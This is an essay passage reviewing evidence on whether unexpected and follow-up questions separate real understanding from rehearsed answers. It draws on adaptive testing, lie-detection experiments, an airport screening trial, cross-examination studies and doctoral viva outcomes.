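Computerized adaptive tests, such as the licensing examination for American nurses, also choose each question based on earlier answers, though mainly to save time. In the simplest version, the developers first try out every question on many people to estimate its difficulty, b. A candidate of ability θ then has a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))) of answering correctly, and the answer provides p(1 − p) units of information about θ. This is 0.25 when the candidate has an even chance, but 0.0475, about a fifth as much, when the question is easy enough that the candidate has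 a 95% chance. The program therefore asks a question that the candidate should have roughly an even chance of answering correctly, revises its estimate of θ, and repeats these steps until the estimate is precise enough.

An examiner who wants to know whether someone has merely rehearsed needs a slightly different rule, which is to pick the question that someone who understands and someone who has rehearsed would answer most differently. Everybody knows when the backup starts, and perhaps nobody knows who made the disks, so neither question is much use. After a good answer about the log, the examiner can skip the easier questions about it and ask about the record count. Shieber remarks in a footnote that choosing each test based on earlier ones can, in theory, make errors far rarer. The counting argument leaves out this benefit of adaptive questioning.

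An oral examiner has to guess the probabilities, though, while the developers of an adaptive test have measured them. An examiner who always looks for the most informative question will also tend to ask everyone the same one, and candidates will eventually start to expect it. Developers of adaptive tests deal with this by limiting how often each question can appear.

### Habits, leaks and general tactics

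The argument for premise 2 assumes that candidates can't predict the questions, but examiners are often more predictable than they think. If an examiner with ten possible follow-ups at each turn always picks from the same three, the 100,000 paths shrink to 243, and a candidate can cover them with 363 answers. Software can be predictable too. One AI examiner kept choosing the same case to discuss.

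Candidates can also learn questions in advance by asking people who took the examination the year before. Radiologists preparing for their board examinations have shared remembered questions in this way. Interactive proofs can be vulnerable to a similar problem. Aaronson notes that they can depend on the physical assumption that the prover can't spy on the verifier and see what the verifier chose.

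Even if the questions stay secret, candidates can learn tactics that work for almost any question. *The flawed Turing test*, a forum post, argues that passing the Turing test would be impressive for an AI designed to track rats across a city, but much less so for one designed to pass. Likewise, passing an oral examination is less impressive for a reviewer who has been coached for one. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist with a few simple tricks. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father, and if it found no key word, it could return to something the person had said earlier. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block suggests that a relatively small stock of memorized conversations combined with such tricks might do as well in a Turing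 test as most people, and Shieber's limit on storage does not rule this out.

A reviewer could say "we'd have to weigh speed against safety" about nearly any choice in nearly any plan, and "we'd want to test that first" about nearly any change to it. Both are sensible replies, and someone who understood the plan might well begin with them. Block notes that Weizenbaum's program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. The hospital's examiner would have to probe the reviewer's answers in the same way, by asking which test the reviewer has in mind and what result would stop the move.

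## Experiments on questioning people with prepared answers

The best-controlled experiments on unexpected questions come from psychologists who study lying. A traveler with something to hide expects an officer to ask about the purpose of the trip and prepares an answer, much as the hospital's reviewer prepares for the quiz. Psychologists call such a prepared story a lie script. The *Unexpected Question Guide*, which the British security research center CREST published for investigators, says that planned lies contain fewer clues than spontaneous ones, but that planning helps only liars who correctly guess the questions, which is premise 2 applied to lying.

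A liar is only partly like a reviewer who has memorized a plan. The liar usually knows the truth and has to keep it out of the answers while watching the interviewer for signs of doubt, which takes effort. The reviewer may have nothing to hide and may sincerely believe that they understand the plan.

*Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies* gives an example of an unexpected question about the details on an identity card: "Is Venezia the chief town of your residence region?" An honest person who lives there knows at once, whereas someone who has only memorized an address has to work it out, and researchers can time the delay. But even a reviewer who understands the hospital's plan has to work out what would happen if the log ran out of space, because they have no memory of it happening. A pause is therefore better evidence of lying than of poor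 understanding.

### A lunch that half the pairs never had

In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs of people about a restaurant lunch. Some pairs had eaten lunch together, and others only pretended they had. An interviewer questioned each person separately, starting with questions the researchers expected liars to have prepared for, such as what the two did in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked about space and time, such as where the two sat in relation to the front door and how long the food took to arrive after the staff took their order. Each person was also asked to draw the layout of the restaurant.

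Pairs of liars agreed with each other about as well as pairs of truth-tellers did on the opening questions, but less well on the unexpected ones. According to *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a review of such research, comparing partners' answers to the unexpected questions correctly classified 60% to 80% of people, where guessing would give 50%. The drawings worked particularly well. This makes sense because a person can say "we sat near the back" without mentioning the door or the bar, but has to place both in a drawing.

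An interviewer who heard only one of the liars might have noticed nothing, because "near the back" is a plausible answer until the other liar says "by the window". The researchers could compare two people's answers, but an examiner usually has only one candidate and has to compare the answers with the plan itself.

A single person can also contradict themselves. *Drawing on Liars Lack of Cognitive Flexibility* (2012) describes an earlier experiment in which liars were less consistent than truth-tellers when they had to give one account as a drawing and the other aloud. The hospital's examiner could have the reviewer sketch where the records are at 3 a.m. and ask about it again ten minutes later, although a reviewer who has memorized a diagram will do well on the sketch.

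Results from people interviewed alone are mixed. In *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012), the psychologist Lara Warmelink and colleagues asked people about trips they did or did not intend to take. They assumed that liars would expect questions about basic facts, but not about transport, planning or the main event of the trip. Liars gave as much detail as truth-tellers on the expected questions and less on the unexpected ones. However, in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (2019), Bogaard and colleagues questioned liars who planned to install a virus on a network computer and truth-tellers who planned to install presentation software. Neither human coders nor software found a difference in how detailed or plausible the two groups' answers were.

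### What the accuracy figures measure

People are poor at spotting lies. More than 20,000 judges across 206 studies had an average accuracy of 54%, according to an analysis cited in Parkhouse and Ormerod's *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (2018).

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled studies of what they call the cognitive approach to lie detection, which involves making the interview mentally harder, encouraging people to say more and asking unexpected questions. They put its overall accuracy at 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. It identified 67% of lies and 67% of truths, while standard interviews identified 47% and 57% respectively. The 71% overall figure is higher than the rates for lies and truths, presumably because not every study reported all three figures. Since it covers all three techniques, an examiner who uses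 only unexpected questions can't count on the same accuracy.

It also mixes two kinds of accuracy. In some studies, people listened to or read an interview and judged whether the speaker was lying. In others, researchers coded the answers, for example by counting details, and tested statistically how well the counts separated known liars from people known to be honest. This can make the answers look more revealing than they would be to someone judging a stranger. When Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) separated the two in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, the statistical classifications were right 78% of the time and the human judges 62%, as Parkhouse and Ormerod report. An examiner who has to decide at the end of a conversation should expect accuracy closer to 62%.

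Levine and colleagues also argued that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, which makes any alternative look good, and that the most favorable results came from the least reliable data. In *A re-analysis that supports our main results* (2017), Vrij and colleagues replied that whether the standard interviews did unusually badly depends on the benchmark. They added that the claimed link between unreliable data and high accuracy was not statistically significant in their critics' own analysis (p = .16), which leaves open whether there is one. But they also called the benefit of the cognitive approach a "modest improvement" and said that their critics had reached the same conclusion, so the two sides disagree less than the titles suggest.

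*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) looked only at human judges. Their average accuracy was 60%, or 55% after a correction for bias. Judges who knew which clues to focus on were right 76% of the time, while those who didn't were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Mac Giolla and Luke warn of large differences between studies and of signs that journals published favorable results more readily. Still, the gap suggests that an unexpected question is of little use to an examiner who doesn't know what a bad answer looks like. For example, an examiner who asks what happens if the copying runs late should know beforehand that a good answer mentions the extra changes in the log.

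Mac Giolla and Luke add that researchers have done little work on countermeasures, such as those a liar who knows the technique might use. This is a large gap for the hospital because its reviewers would face the questioning repeatedly.

### When surprise is not enough

Parkhouse and Ormerod ran an experiment with 120 students at the University of Sussex. Half of the students planned a route for five minutes, then fetched box files from a remote building on campus. The other half received the same instructions and map, but spent the five minutes preparing to pretend they had done the task. Ten doctoral students then interviewed them, using fixed lists of ten questions. The first five were general questions about the task. The last five were either further general questions, questions about planning, or questions about space and time, such as where the boxes had been in relation to the door.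 Afterwards, 111 visitors to a university open day read some of the transcripts and judged who was lying.

| Last five questions | Who judged | Truth-tellers judged correctly | Liars judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Interviewers | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| Planning | Interviewers | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Space and time | Interviewers | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| General | Readers | 60% | 43% | 52% |
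| Planning | Readers | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Space and time | Readers | 67% | 70% | 68% |

With general questions, the interviewers believed most people and caught only one liar in five. Parkhouse and Ormerod conclude that unexpected questions seem to help only people who judge the interview afterwards. But their table shows that interviewers and readers did almost equally well with questions about space and time, at 65% and 68%. The interviewers' result narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is based on only 40 judgments, compared with 222 for the readers. The readers judged only 20 transcripts, so a few very poor liars could have raised their score.

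The planning questions are more instructive for an examiner. One was what the person would have done if they had been unable to enter the second building's room by the main door. An examiner might change a condition in the same way when asking about the hospital's plan, but such questions did little to expose the liars. However, the liars had the map and had been warned about the door in their instructions. They probably understood the task about as well as the truth-tellers but hadn't carried it out. The question about the boxes was harder for them because it required a memory they didn't have.

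So the poor results for planning questions suggest that surprise alone doesn't make a question effective, but they aren't evidence against using planning questions to test understanding.

In *The Effects of Unexpected Questions on Detecting Familiar and Unfamiliar Lies* (Warmelink, Vrij and colleagues, 2013), 66 people read interviews in which speakers answered unexpected questions, truthfully or falsely, about topics they knew well or badly. Questions about details helped readers recognize lies about unfamiliar topics but not familiar ones, presumably because someone who grew up in a restaurant, for example, can invent convincing details about a shift as a waiter. Questions about background helped with both.

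Sarne and colleagues raised the problem of questions that can be answered from general theory. The same problem arises when a reviewer knows databases well but has barely read the hospital's plan. The examiner has to ask questions specific to this plan, such as why the ten-minute block comes after the copying and not before it.

Parkhouse and Ormerod's experiment was also a fairly weak test of rehearsal. The liars had five minutes to prepare, and even the general questions, which were meant to be expected, averaged 4.1 on a scale from 1 (completely expected) to 7 (completely unexpected). The other questions averaged 5.4. The interviewers had to keep to their lists, so the experiment tested unexpected questions but not follow-up questions.

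In this experiment, unexpected questions made the interview harder for both liars and truth-tellers, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The usual theory is that they are harder only for liars, because truth-tellers can rely on memory. In *Well done! Or how to Avoid Dangers of Pseudoscience*, Krüger, Feijoo-Fernández and Ghelfi (2025) warn that demanding interview techniques can overload some people, and that the interviewer may then wrongly suspect them. Candidates who understand a plan would probably find unexpected questions harder too, because they have to work out an answer rather than remember it.

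### Three minutes at the airport

The most realistic test was at major European airports. Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a needle in a haystack*, compared the usual screening interview with their own method, Controlled Cognitive Engagement. In the usual interview, agents ask every passenger the same questions about luggage and travel plans and look for signs of nervousness. Frequent flyers sometimes answered before the agent had finished asking.

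The new method is closer to an oral examination. The agent starts with friendly conversation, to put the passenger at ease and see how they normally talk. Then the agent asks an open question that the passenger is unlikely to have predicted, and the answer commits the passenger to a version of the facts. Next, the agent asks a focused question to check something the passenger should know if that version is true. Bower's *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* gives the example of asking someone who claims to have studied at Oxford how to get from the train station to the university by public transport. The agent goes through the cycle three times and then decides whether to let the passenger through.

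*Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement method* (Dando and Ormerod, 2020) describes these checks as "unexpected tests of expected knowledge". The test must be unexpected because a liar can prepare for one they expect. It must also cover something an honest passenger can be expected to know, or failing it means little. For example, an Oxford graduate who cycled everywhere may know nothing about the buses.

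For the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 security agents to a week of classroom training and a week of on-the-job training. The other 83 carried on as before. Over eight months, 204 mock passengers went through the security lines, about one for every thousand real passengers. According to University of Wolverhampton's *New airport security screening method more than 20 times as successful* (2014), the mock passengers included acting students and undercover police detectives. Each had a week to research a false identity, such as a telecommunications engineer flying to Chicago for an amateur fencing competition. They earned £60 for taking part and another £60 if they got through.

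Agents using the new method caught 66% of the mock passengers, while those using the old one caught fewer than 5%. Interviews averaged about three minutes with either method. In a sample of 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow, Dando and Ormerod found that agents trained in the new method asked about 10 questions and drew about 200 words from passengers, while the other agents asked 27 questions and drew only 26 words. As questioning went on, the mock passengers gradually said less and gave less information.

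Genuine passengers did not seem to mind the unexpected questions. Those who had the new interview rated it 4.5 out of 5 for enjoyment, compared with 3.1 for the old one, though some found it odd and one was not sure it had been a security check.

Bower reports that agents using either method flagged a fraction of 1% of genuine passengers, and nobody knows how many of those were lying about something. Even a rate that low matters when liars are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 passengers are liars and agents flag 0.5% of the genuine ones. They would catch 66 liars but also flag about 500 genuine passengers, so only about one flagged passenger in nine would be a liar.

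At the hospital, rehearsed reviewers are probably much more common than one in a thousand. If one in five had only rehearsed, an examiner with the same rates who questioned 1,000 reviewers would rightly fail 132, wrongly fail 4, and pass the other 68 who had only rehearsed. But the examiner would probably wrongly fail more than 4, because honest travelers know their own lives far better than most good reviewers know a forty-page plan.

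The trained agents caught 60% of mock passengers in the first month and 72% in the sixth, while the other group's rate fell from 6% to zero. Ormerod and Dando's conference slides give slightly different figures for the trained agents, 63% and 74%. Practice may well have helped, but 204 mock passengers over eight months is about 25 a month, so a gain of 12 percentage points is about three people, which could easily be chance.

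The gap between 66% and 5% is far too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. The trained agents had two weeks of extra instruction, asked different questions, followed up the answers and paid attention to what passengers said, while the other agents used a method that caught almost nobody. A third group, trained for two weeks to ask a fixed list of unusual questions, would have shown how much the follow-ups added. The psychologist Mark Frank also objected that the mock passengers knew they were in no danger of arrest, so they may not have shown the signs of nervousness that agents using the old method look for. Ormerod and Dando market the method through a company, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

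### Testing understanding directly

The airport trial gives some support to premise 2, because three minutes of questions that built on their answers exposed most of the liars, even after a week's preparation. But the liars lacked the everyday knowledge that comes from living the life they claimed, such as how a fencing competition works or which bus goes to the university, rather than a grasp of how the steps of a plan fit together. None of these experiments compared people who understood something with people who had only memorized answers about it.

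Researchers could use a simple experiment to test whether follow-up questions reveal more than surprising questions alone. Two groups would study the five steps of the hospital's plan for an hour. One group would memorize model answers to fifty likely questions, while the other would trace what happens to various records during the night. Everyone would then take a quiz on the fifty questions, which the memorizers should pass easily. Next, half of each group would answer a fixed list of surprising questions, and the other half would face an examiner who could follow up on their answers. Judges who didn't know who was in which group would mark the transcripts. If follow-ups do reveal more, the two groups' marks should differ more among the people who faced the examiner.

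The researchers could not assume that nobody in the first group understood the plan, since some people would work it out while memorizing the answers. They would need to measure understanding separately, for example with a simulated database move in which the log fills up and the participant has to decide what to do.

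## Cross-examination in court

Premise 3 is that someone who understands can show it under unscripted questioning. Cross-examination tests this premise more severely than most examinations do, because the questioner is an opponent. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "beyond any doubt the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In his treatise on evidence, first published in 1904, he ranked it above trial by jury as the great contribution of Anglo-American law to trial procedure.

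There is a good case that cross-examination helps expose liars. A witness first tells their story to a friendly lawyer, who has no reason to ask about the gaps in it. The opposing lawyer has every reason to look for them. Under that questioning, a liar has to invent new details on the spot and keep them consistent with everything said so far, and with documents and witnesses the liar may not know about, while an honest witness only has to remember. If the questioning damages the credibility of liars but not of honest witnesses, a jury has good reason to believe a witness who gets through it. Some AI researchers want AI systems to cross-examine each other because an opponent has this incentive to look for gaps.

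According to Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012), in *Disorder in the courtroom?*, many lawyers firmly believe that cross-examination poses no problem for a witness who is telling the truth. This belief is premise 3 applied to witnesses, and psychologists have tested it.

### What the cross-examiner wants

A cross-examiner wants the witness to agree with facts that help the client and the jury to doubt the rest, whereas an examiner wants to find out what a candidate knows. Cross-examiners usually ask leading questions, which suggest their own answers, as in "You never got into the front seat at any stage, did you?" Police interviewers prefer open questions, such as asking a witness to describe everything that happened, because the answers tend to be accurate. But Zajac and colleagues cite a legal text that calls open questions "disastrous" in cross-examination, since the witness might say something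 harmful. Textbooks also advise lawyers to approach topics indirectly with the other side's witnesses, but to take their own witnesses through events in order.

Advocates learn not to ask a question unless they can predict the answer, so they plan much of a cross-examination in advance. *Undermine the Witness in Strong Cross-Examination* (2003), a Daily Journal article for lawyers, agrees with Wigmore that cross-examination helps to discover the truth, then recommends mastering the facts and developing a systematic approach.

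A lawyer who can predict a witness's answer learns almost nothing from hearing it, even if the question surprises the witness. This doesn't bother the lawyer, who is asking for the jury's benefit and chooses what the jury hears.

### Witnesses who gave up correct answers

In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some of the students then discussed it with a partner who, unknown to them, had seen a slightly different version. About four weeks after the students gave their first accounts, a trainee barrister cross-examined them. The barrister knew that an imaginary client would benefit if the students changed their accounts on four particular points.

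Under cross-examination, 73% of the students changed their answer on at least one of the four points and 14% on three, but nobody changed all four. They gave up correct answers as well as incorrect ones, and their accuracy fell by 26%. Students who had talked to a partner had been less accurate than the others beforehand, but the cross-examination removed this difference, which a good test should bring out. The experiment was small and had no comparison group that was asked plain questions after four weeks, so some of the changes may have been ordinary forgetting.

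There are more experiments on children. Zajac and Hayne (2003) took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later an interviewer asked them what had happened, then asked four yes-or-no questions. After another eight months the children watched a recording of this interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. If a child had reported trying on handcuffs, for example, the interviewer might express disbelief and suggest that someone had told the child to say so.

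Zajac and colleagues report that 85% of the children changed at least one answer and a third changed all four. They were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Their final accuracy was no better than chance, even among children who had answered everything correctly the first time.

Nine- and ten-year-olds did better, in that they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. But they still changed 43% of their right answers, which can lower overall accuracy when most answers are right to begin with. For example, a witness who started with eight right answers out of ten, then corrected both mistakes but changed 43% of the right answers, would end up with six or seven right.

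Forgetting can't explain most of this. In a later experiment, the children did equally badly whether they were cross-examined one to three days or eight months after the first interview. A week after the cross-examination, someone who had been on the outing with them asked the original questions again, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level, so they still knew the answers they had stopped giving. In another experiment, repeating the original questions also lowered accuracy, but cross-examination lowered it several times as much.

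Most of these interviewers followed a script, so they couldn't press harder when a child started to waver. Henry, Crane and colleagues (2021), in *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children*, let experienced barristers question 176 children in their own way. The children had seen one man take another's keys or phone about 11 months earlier. The barristers had a statement from the imaginary defendant containing seven false points, and could challenge a child up to four times on each. Nearly all the children (94%) agreed with at least one false point, but only five agreed with all seven.

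Thirty-three of the children had help from a registered intermediary, a professional who helps vulnerable witnesses and lawyers understand each other. The intermediaries left the choice of topics to the barristers but asked for short questions with one point each and no "didn't he?" at the end. They also reminded the children that they could say "I don't know". Children were scored from 0 if they agreed at the first challenge to 2 if they never agreed. After adjustment for other differences, those with an intermediary scored 0.63 points higher than those who had a standard interview and no intermediary. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the difference, but the intermediaries also met each child beforehand and stayed with them during the questioning, which may also have helped.

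A hospital reviewer is an adult and should be harder to pressure than a six-year-old. A reviewer who understands the plan can also go back to step 3 and work out the answer again, whereas an eyewitness facing someone who insists that the lockers were purple can only consult the same memory. Pressure should therefore do less harm to understanding than to memory, though none of these experiments tested that.

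### Liars and truth-tellers under the same pressure

Pressure that makes people change true answers could still be useful if it made them change false ones more often. Zajac, Irvine and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* with 65 children aged 6 to 11, who each played three computer games with a parent. Half of the parents, working with the researchers, coached their child to say falsely that two activities had taken place. For the other children, both activities did take place.

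The researchers kept the 56 children who then reported both activities, so that liars and truth-tellers started with the same story. An interviewer questioned them again, using both neutral questions and challenges in the style of a cross-examination. When the questions were neutral, the children mostly stuck to their story whether it was true or not. When challenged, the liars became more accurate and the truth-tellers correspondingly less accurate, so neither style of questioning separated the two groups.

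This may explain why lawyers have so much faith in the method. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that a challenge makes 40% of liars and 40% of honest witnesses back down. A witness who backs down is then no more likely to be lying than one who doesn't. But a lawyer who believes that the other side's witnesses are lying will see 40% of them back down, and will naturally conclude that cross-examination exposes liars.

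*The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* (Fogliati and Bussey, 2015) found a similar pattern among 149 children in kindergarten and third grade. Cross-examination was better than repeating the original questions at getting the truth out of children who had lied as coached. That result alone would support Wigmore, but cross-examination also led children who had told the truth without any coaching to take back true accusations.

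These experiments come closest in this field to comparing rehearsed answers with real knowledge. They are evidence against using expressions of disbelief as a test, but weaker evidence against follow-up questions in general. An honest child and a coached one have much the same reason to change their answer when told "I don't think that happened", but a question about what appeared on the screen might be harder for the coached child.

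### Whether watching helps the jury

A cross-examination could upset the witness and still help the jury decide whom to believe. In *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) tested this with honest witnesses, half of whom were mistaken. The 128 witnesses watched a video of a man switching bags at an airport and then picked someone from a photo lineup. Some lineups didn't include the man, so any choice from them was wrong. The experimenter told half of the witnesses "Good job! You got the guy". Such praise tends to make witnesses more confident.

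All the witnesses then testified on video, and an interviewer cross-examined them about whether anyone had commented on their choice and whether this had influenced them. Another 128 people each watched four witnesses and judged whether they had picked the right man. Only half of these evaluators saw the cross-examination.

| Witnesses | Cross-examination shown? | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed |
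|---|---|---|---|
| Heard no comment | No | 66% | 36% |
| Heard no comment | Yes | 75% | 30% |
| Heard "Good job!" | No | 64% | 53% |
| Heard "Good job!" | Yes | 72% | 61% |

Among witnesses who had heard the praise, the gap between accurate and mistaken ones was 11 percentage points with or without cross-examination, even though 92% of those cross-examined eventually conceded that the remark might have affected their testimony. Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest that evaluators may not know how misleading such praise is, or may even have taken it as a sign that the witness was right. Among witnesses who had not heard it, the gap grew from 30 points to 45, but the effect of cross-examination was not statistically significant. These witnesses also faced little more than a question or two about whether anyone had commented on their choice.

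Wigmore's claim can be defended on the grounds that the cross-examination was very narrow, because the interviewer never challenged what the witnesses said about the man or the bags. A weaker defence is that his claim was about liars and these witnesses were sincere. Sincere mistakes may be the bigger problem for the hospital, since a reviewer can honestly overestimate how well they understand a plan.

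In an earlier experiment, which Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe, Gary Wells and colleagues (1979) compared a flimsy cross-examination made up of open questions with an adversarial one designed to bring out contradictions. People who watched the adversarial version were better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Some of the adversarial questions assumed something false, such as that the culprit was wearing a jacket. A witness with a clear memory can correct the mistake, and a jury can learn from whether the witness does.

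### Preparing the witness

Courts have also had to decide how much a witness may rehearse. The leading English case, *R v Momodou* (2005), followed a disturbance at an immigration center whose staff attended training before they gave evidence. In *R v FGD* (2026), the Court of Appeal quotes the earlier judges' reasons for prohibiting such training: an honest witness may shift the emphasis of their account to fit what they think is a more accurate version, and a dishonest one will quickly work out how to improve theirs.

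English courts allow witness familiarization, which means explaining the layout of the courtroom, the order of events and who does what. The Bar Council's guidance for barristers, *Witness Preparation* (2005), accepts a mock cross-examination only if its facts are unlike those of the real case. American lawyers have more freedom. Douglas's *Witness Training* (2023) describes how they set up mock courtrooms and cross-examine witnesses on the actual evidence they are going to give.

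Familiarizing witnesses with cross-examination seems to help them answer accurately. Wheatcroft and Ellison (2012), in *Evidence in Court*, showed 60 people a crime and had a practicing barrister question them in a mock courtroom, using either a complicated script or a simpler equivalent. The half who had received a booklet about cross-examination gave more correct answers and made fewer errors than the rest. The booklet couldn't have taught them anything about the crime, so it must have helped them report what they already knew. This gives premise 3 some support, although the experiment didn't include liars, whom the booklet might have helped as well.

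Rehearsing the evidence itself is riskier. In another experiment by Wells and colleagues (1981), people saw a staged theft and tried to identify the thief. The researchers then warned half of them that a defense lawyer would try to discredit them, and told them to rehearse answers to likely questions. Among witnesses who had picked the wrong person, those told to prepare were more confident under cross-examination than the others.

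The hospital could adapt the English rule by letting reviewers practice on last month's plan while keeping this week's questions secret. It has less reason than a court to ban rehearsal entirely, because rehearsal can distort a witness's memory but may help a reviewer learn the plan.

### Documents and disclosure

*R v FGD* also shows that lawyers can follow up an answer by asking for records, which psychologists mostly left out of their experiments. The complainant in a rape trial had asked an AI system for help preparing for court, and it produced a summary of their account and 24 likely questions with suggested answers. During cross-examination, the defense lawyer challenged the complainant about where they had been at a particular time. The complainant went home, searched their online storage and produced screenshots to prove where they had been. The defense then asked to see everything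 on the phone, and the download contained the AI system's questions and answers.

The trial judge decided that a fair trial was now impossible and stopped the case. The Court of Appeal disagreed. The jury could read everything the AI system had suggested, and the complainant's main evidence was an interview they had apparently recorded years before using the system.

Defenders of cross-examination can fairly point out that a questioner in the laboratory often has nothing to show the witness and can only express doubt, while a lawyer in a real case may have phone records, emails and earlier statements. A jury could easily miss a contradiction between page 40 of one document and page 3 of another unless a lawyer shows the witness both and asks for an explanation. A judge can also stop unfair questions, and the lawyer who called the witness can question them again afterward.

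Zajac and colleagues acknowledge that the seriousness of a real trial might make children more careful than in an experiment. But they point out that real cross-examinations can last for hours in an intimidating room, while their experiments used at most 40 questions in a room at the child's school. In transcripts of actual trials, 75% of child witnesses changed at least one part of their testimony under cross-examination. Some of those changes may have been corrections, but the transcripts can't show how many.

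The defenders' reply is convincing about documents, but it doesn't show that honest witnesses have nothing to fear from leading questions. In *FGD*, the phone exposed the coaching, and a polite request to account for the evening might have led to the same search.

### Challenging an answer without bullying the candidate

Suppose the hospital's reviewer correctly says that a prescription entered at 2 a.m. will be in the new database by 6. If the examiner replies, "You can't really be sure of that, can you?", a reviewer who understands the plan might back down out of politeness or caution, and so might one who was guessing. If the examiner instead asks how the prescription gets there, the reviewer who understands the plan can explain the log, and the one who was guessing probably can't. This question also gives neither of them a reason to abandon a correct answer.

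Examiners don't have to be gentle, as long as their objections have some content. This examiner could say that the copying started at 11 p.m., three hours before the doctor entered the prescription, and ask how the copy could include it. That directly challenges a correct answer, but a reviewer who understands step 3 can respond to it. Similarly, the witness could use what they knew to reject the false question about the jacket. The children at the police station could not use what they knew about handcuffs to answer an adult who said they had made it up.

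An examiner who challenges only wrong answers will soon teach candidates that a challenge means they have made a mistake. It is better to challenge right answers about as often, and to tell candidates beforehand that this will happen and that they may disagree or say "I don't know". The examiner should also have nothing to gain from a candidate's failure.

If the reviewer drops a correct answer, the examiner can ask what was wrong with it and return to the subject later in neutral words. The children went back to their original answers after a week, but a reviewer may need only ten minutes. A reviewer who then gives the right answer again and can explain it probably understood it all along and didn't want to argue.

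## The thesis defense

A thesis defense avoids much of what goes wrong in court. The examiners know the field, have read the whole thesis and gain nothing if the candidate fails. They question one person, usually for an hour or more, about something that person has studied for years. If unscripted questions can't show whether someone understands a document under these conditions, they probably can't do so with a hospital reviewer who has only twenty minutes.

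The Australian university UNSW (2022) requires its doctoral examination to establish that the candidate "fully understands the work and its wider implications" and, separately, to verify the candidate's contribution.

### Whether the decision is still open

Lantsoght (2022), in *Doctoral defence formats*, classified the oral defenses of 24 countries, including these five.

| Country | Who asks the questions | Has the university already accepted the thesis? |
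|---|---|---|
| Britain | Two examiners, in private | No |
| United States | A committee that has usually followed the research from the start, in private, in public or both | No |
| Netherlands | A committee of up to eight, in public | Yes |
| Sweden | An "opponent", in public, while three professors watch and judge | Yes |
| Belgium | A committee, first in private and then in public | Not at the private defense, but by the public one |

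Candidates defend the thesis after publication in 13 of the 24 countries and before publication in ten. Belgium has one defense of each kind. Dutch candidates defend a printed thesis that the committee has already approved, and they receive their diploma at the end. Failing at that point is almost impossible, according to Lantsoght (2022) in *Effectiveness of Doctoral Defense Preparation Methods*.

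An American committee has usually approved the research proposal and discussed the work with the candidate for years, so it should know who did the research. British examiners may be meeting the candidate for the first time. According to Times Higher Education's *Are PhD vivas still fit for purpose?*, they assess the thesis separately and usually compare their views before the viva, which can last from 90 minutes to five hours. The result is officially still open at that point, but only 12 of the 20 British universities that Carolyn Jackson and Penny Tinkler studied around 2000 let examiners fail a candidate because of the viva.

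### How often the viva changes the result

Most vivas only confirm what the examiners already thought. This was true of 74% of vivas in a 2001 study by Jackson and Tinkler, cited in Houston's *A study of the PhD examination* (2018). Examiners told 32% of the candidates their verdict at the start, so the questions that followed were unlikely to be much of a test.

Houston also watched ten British vivas and interviewed 43 people, including examiners, supervisors and candidates. Eleven of them estimated how much each part of the examination counts, on average giving the thesis about 80% and the viva 20%. They presumably didn't mean that a candidate with an excellent thesis and no understanding of it should score 80%. One examiner objected to the question because a candidate must both write a defensible thesis and defend it.

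In one of the ten cases, the questioning clearly changed the result. The thesis contained a poor statistical analysis, and the examiners couldn't tell from the text why it was poor. During the viva it became clear that the candidate "literally didn't know enough", and what might have been minor corrections became major ones. In another viva, an examiner who had doubts about the thesis gradually became convinced that the candidate understood the results and had done the work largely alone.

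Outright failure is rare. Ten of the 14 examiners who gave figures to Houston had never failed anyone, and another had failed one candidate in 18 examinations. Major corrections are more common, though estimates from examiners and supervisors ranged from none to a third of candidates. In Lantsoght's international survey of 204 people who had defended a thesis, 68.5% passed without corrections, 28% had to make minor corrections and 3.5% major ones.

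### The Australian comparison

Australian universities long examined doctoral candidates on the written thesis alone, partly because flying in examiners was impractical. Kiley, in *Rethinking the Australian doctoral examination process*, lists confirming that the work is the candidate's own among the usual aims of doctoral examinations. Examiners who never speak to the candidate have few ways to confirm this.

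Lovat, Holbrook and colleagues (2015), in *Examining doctoral examination and the question of the Viva*, compared Australia's system with those of Britain and New Zealand. According to Houston's summary, examiners in all three countries tended to prefer the system they knew. Several British examiners could not imagine doing without a viva, yet Lovat and colleagues found that vivas rarely changed the judgment of the thesis. They argued that if the viva were essential to the decision, they would have seen its influence. But Australian universities normally appointed three outside examiners, and the extra reader may have made up for the lack of a viva.

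The University of South Australia added an oral defense in 2016, which makes a before-and-after comparison possible for individual candidates. Examiners there send in written reports and preliminary recommendations, then question the candidate and agree on a final result. In slides for candidates, McCulloch and Bageas (2024), in *Preparing for your Oral Defence*, reported that 237 of those examined from 2019 to 2023 got the same result after the defense and 120 got a higher one. A later article by McCulloch, Bageas and a colleague separated out a few who did worse. Student Voice AI's *Viva results and candidate experience need separate scrutiny* (2026) gives its figures:

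| Result after the defense | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 120 | 34% |
| Same | 232 | 65% |
| Lower | 5 | 1.4% |

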